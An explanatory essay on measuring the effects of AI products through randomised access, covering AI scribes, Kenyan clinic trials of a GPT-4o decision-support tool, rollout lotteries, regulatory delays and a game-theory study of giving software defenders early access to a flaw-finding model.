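People who get access to a product through a lottery still choose whether to use it. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of AI scribes (software that drafts medical notes from recorded conversations), describes an emergency department where doctors used a scribe in 11 percent of visits. The top tenth of users accounted for 70 percent of that use. Overall use was concentrated in less serious cases, so comparing visits with and without the scribe would partly compare mild cases with serious ones.

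UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, used a stepped-wedge trial for its own scribe because it couldn't give the product to all its practitioners at once, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*. The 66 practitioners saved about 0.36 hours of documentation a day.

A random offer can also help to estimate the effect of use. Suppose a developer offers an assistant to a random half of its customers. Of those with an offer, 30 percent use it and 12 in 1,000 suffer a fraud. Of the rest, 5 percent get in through someone else's account and 11 in 1,000 suffer a fraud. The effect of the offer is 1 extra fraud per 1,000 customers, and

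effect of use = (12 − 11) ÷ (0.30 − 0.05) = 4 per 1,000 users

Economists call the offer an *instrument*. The lottery alone justifies the estimate of 1 extra fraud per 1,000 customers offered the assistant. The estimate of 4 per 1,000 users also requires that the offer affects fraud only by getting people to use the assistant, that it doesn't put anyone off using it, and that one customer's use doesn't affect another's risk. If the invitation includes a scam warning that prevents 0.5 frauds per 1,000, the true effect of use is 1.5 ÷ 0.25 = 6. Even when all the conditions hold, the result describes only customers who use the assistant because of the offer. It doesn't cover the 5 percent who would get access without one, and they may be the riskiest users.

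### Two lotteries in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, has taken part in two studies that randomised clinicians' access to an AI tool called AI Consult. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge red alerts but could ignore the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (95 percent interval 7 to 24) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18).

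The assignment was sound, although some clinicians left before the rollout began, leaving 57 with access and 49 without. The measure of error is less reliable. Physicians judged visits from the clinicians' notes, and the tool encouraged fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

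The result also depends on how Penda introduced the tool. During the first month, when Penda was still adjusting the tool and speeding up its responses, treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which was not statistically significant. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The 13 percent reduction is therefore the combined effect of access, coaching and feedback.

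Penda could track the campaign's progress because the tool also ran silently for clinicians without access. At the start, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. The share later fell to 20 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40 percent among the others. A developer testing a new safeguard could likewise run it silently for customers still waiting for it and count what it would have blocked.

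The later trial measured what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and published the results in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. A statistician assigned 52 clinicians to use the tool and 51 to work without it. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians were assigned the tool (102 of 4,693) and 2.0 percent of the others (94 of 4,654).

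After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent *lower* with the tool, but the 95 percent interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The direction probably changed because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and the others saw 401, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585.

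A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the failure rate without the tool is 3 percent at one clinic and 1 percent at another, and the tool cuts both by a quarter. If the first clinic supplies 80 percent of the patients in the tool group but 40 percent of those in the comparison group, the overall rates are

with the tool: 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 1.95 percent

without it: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 percent

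Drawing lots separately within each clinic, as Penda did in the earlier study, makes such an imbalance less likely. In a regional release, drawing lots within risk groups would help for the same reason.

Both studies estimate the effect of access to the tool, not of following its advice. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts from the trial, clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases and not at all in 23 percent. A configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group the tool, and colleagues in the same clinic could pass on what they had learned. All three would tend to shrink the measured difference.

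### Why fewer errors need not mean healthier patients

Korom and colleagues' figures imply that about 57 percent of visits without the tool contained a treatment error. Yet among patients who answered a follow-up call, only 4.3 percent of those treated without the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8 percent of those whose clinicians had it. Most of these patients recovered whether or not the physicians found fault with their treatment.

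If one treatment error in 50 led to a treatment failure, preventing errors in 7.2 percent of visits would lower the failure rate by only 0.14 percentage points, from 2.0 to 1.86 percent. Detecting that difference would take nearly 290,000 patients, even without allowing for differences between clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent.

Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 patients. Enrolling that many at the trial's pace would take more than three years, and the model would be long out of date by then.

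Patients' own judgements can also be misleading. In the earlier study, patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after a clinician gave them inappropriate medicine (8 percent) than after appropriate treatment (12 percent). Some probably wanted the unnecessary drugs. A tool that reduced overprescribing could therefore look worse if it were judged by how many patients seek care elsewhere.

The trial is more informative about common harms than rare ones. The tool's estimated effect on treatment failure ranges from 13 fewer to 1 more per 1,000 patients, so a large increase is unlikely. But there were only 14 deaths or hospitalisations with the tool and 17 without it, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that the similar numbers don't establish equal safety.

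### Delays imposed from outside

If access isn't assigned by lottery, a government order or a regulator's backlog may still provide a usable comparison. An order removes the adopter's choice of date, but the government may have acted because of the harm it expected. Whether that matters depends on the outcome being studied. Italy blocked ChatGPT over privacy, which had little to do with how much code Italian programmers would otherwise have written. The American order that interrupted access to Fable 5 responded to a security concern, so it is a weaker basis for studying cyberattacks than for studying programmers' output.

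An order can also change several things at once, as when Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. If officials warn the public or tighten banking rules at the same time, the analyst can estimate only the combined effect of all the changes.

When an event happens is sometimes closer to random than whether it happens. Roth and Sant'Anna cite a study of American Social Security offices in which local characteristics predicted which offices would close but not when. Comparing offices that closed early with those that closed later was therefore more credible than comparing them with offices that stayed open. The same could apply to AI products that a regulator eventually approves everywhere, if staffing and paperwork determined the approval dates. The analyst should check whether harm before approval predicts the approval date, though the check can miss a real connection.

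A regulator with a backlog of applications could review applicants with similar risks in random order, which would create an experiment with almost no extra work.

### What a lottery costs

The most common objection to a lottery is that people in the waiting group lose the product's benefits. A lottery adds no delay when a developer can't supply everyone at once, as at UW Health. Otherwise the waiting group does lose benefits, and promising everyone access later only reduces that loss. A stepped-wedge schedule makes this promise, so it ends with universal access even if the product turns out to be harmful. The developer should therefore say in advance what result would stop the rollout.

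Competitive pressure makes long delays unlikely, but a developer may still be able to make a small group of customers wait. Suppose a product has 100 million customers, 5 percent of them wait, and the harm occurs once per million user-months without the product. Detecting a doubling of the harm would require about 12 expected events in the waiting group, compared with 23 in the earlier calculation for two equal groups, because the group with access is so large that chance hardly affects its rate. Five million waiting customers would produce 12 events in about two and a half months. Detecting a 50 percent increase would take about eight months. Neither estimate accounts for customers who switch to a rival product. Comparing individual customers also can't measure harm to other people, such as victims of a scammer who has access.

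Every staged release makes access unequal, but a lottery at least treats similar regions alike and leaves less room for favouritism. Consent is a harder problem. UW Health's practitioners agreed to take part in the research, but many potential victims of AI-assisted fraud will never use the assistant and can't opt out of the risk. Ethics committees waived consent for the antibiotic programme because they judged the risk minimal, and that reasoning wouldn't apply to a product that might cause serious harm.

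The first group to get the release also bears any harm that tests missed. In the Penda trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. A developer can set up a similar board, but it should compare fraud between cohorts, because total fraud might rise for other reasons. If the board orders a pause, all the remaining release dates should move back together so that the order stays random. Repeated reviews need a stricter significance threshold, because three evenly spaced reviews at the usual 5 percent level give about an 11 percent chance of a false alarm.

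A lottery does not make it acceptable to test for a catastrophe by waiting to see whether one happens. A catastrophe might also harm the comparison group as much as the adopters. For such risks, developers have to rely on estimates like those of Anterola and colleagues, who judge release conditions by expected harm. They concluded that, as of June 2026, public access to the most advanced models exceeded their proposed limit and only internal use clearly fell below it. Access for vetted customers might also fall below it if independent audits confirmed that the safeguards worked. The developer has to judge expected harm first, then hold a lottery only among the forms of release it finds acceptable.

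### Giving defenders a head start

An AI model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and the defenders who fix the flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) uses game theory to argue that defenders should get such a model first. In the game, a developer chooses how many weeks defenders have exclusive access, and then a defender and an attacker race to find the same flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write code to exploit it. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install.

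Each step has a fixed weekly chance of success, so a step with a 25 percent chance takes four weeks on average. These are the average times for a single flaw at the paper's rates, assuming the attacker doesn't work backwards from a published patch.

| | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has a working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender has it, and the attacker uses Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

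On average, the attacker finishes about three weeks before the defender after a simultaneous release, but the defender finishes about a week and a half before the attacker when given a head start. For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start is 24 weeks when there are two flaws to fix and 12 weeks when there is one. Across the model releases they examined, some head start was better than none in 80 to 95 percent of simulations that varied the success rates.

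The case for some head start is more convincing than the figure of 168 days. Five simulated experts, all versions of GPT-5.1 with different instructions, estimated the success rates from benchmark results. Landolt and colleagues assumed a cost of delay because they had no public data on it, and a higher cost shortens the head start. They also left out competition between developers. If a rival releases an equally capable model after a month, the defenders' advantage largely disappears.

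A defender-first policy conflicts with a fully random order, which would give some attackers the model as early as the defenders. The developer can compromise by deciding which organisations are eligible and drawing lots only among those. Suppose 200 organisations qualify as defenders and the developer can support 50 at first. It might admit the 20 most critical without a lottery and leave them out of the analysis. It might then draw lots for the other 30 places, with 20 going to 60 high-priority organisations (a one-in-three chance each) and 10 to the remaining 120 (one in twelve). The analyst compares winners with losers within each group, so the unequal odds cause no bias.

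Such a lottery would still tend to understate the benefit of early access. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and those fixes protect organisations on the waiting list too. The lottery also can't be used to estimate the harm from a later public release, because attackers and everyone else outside the eligible group would get the model on the same day.
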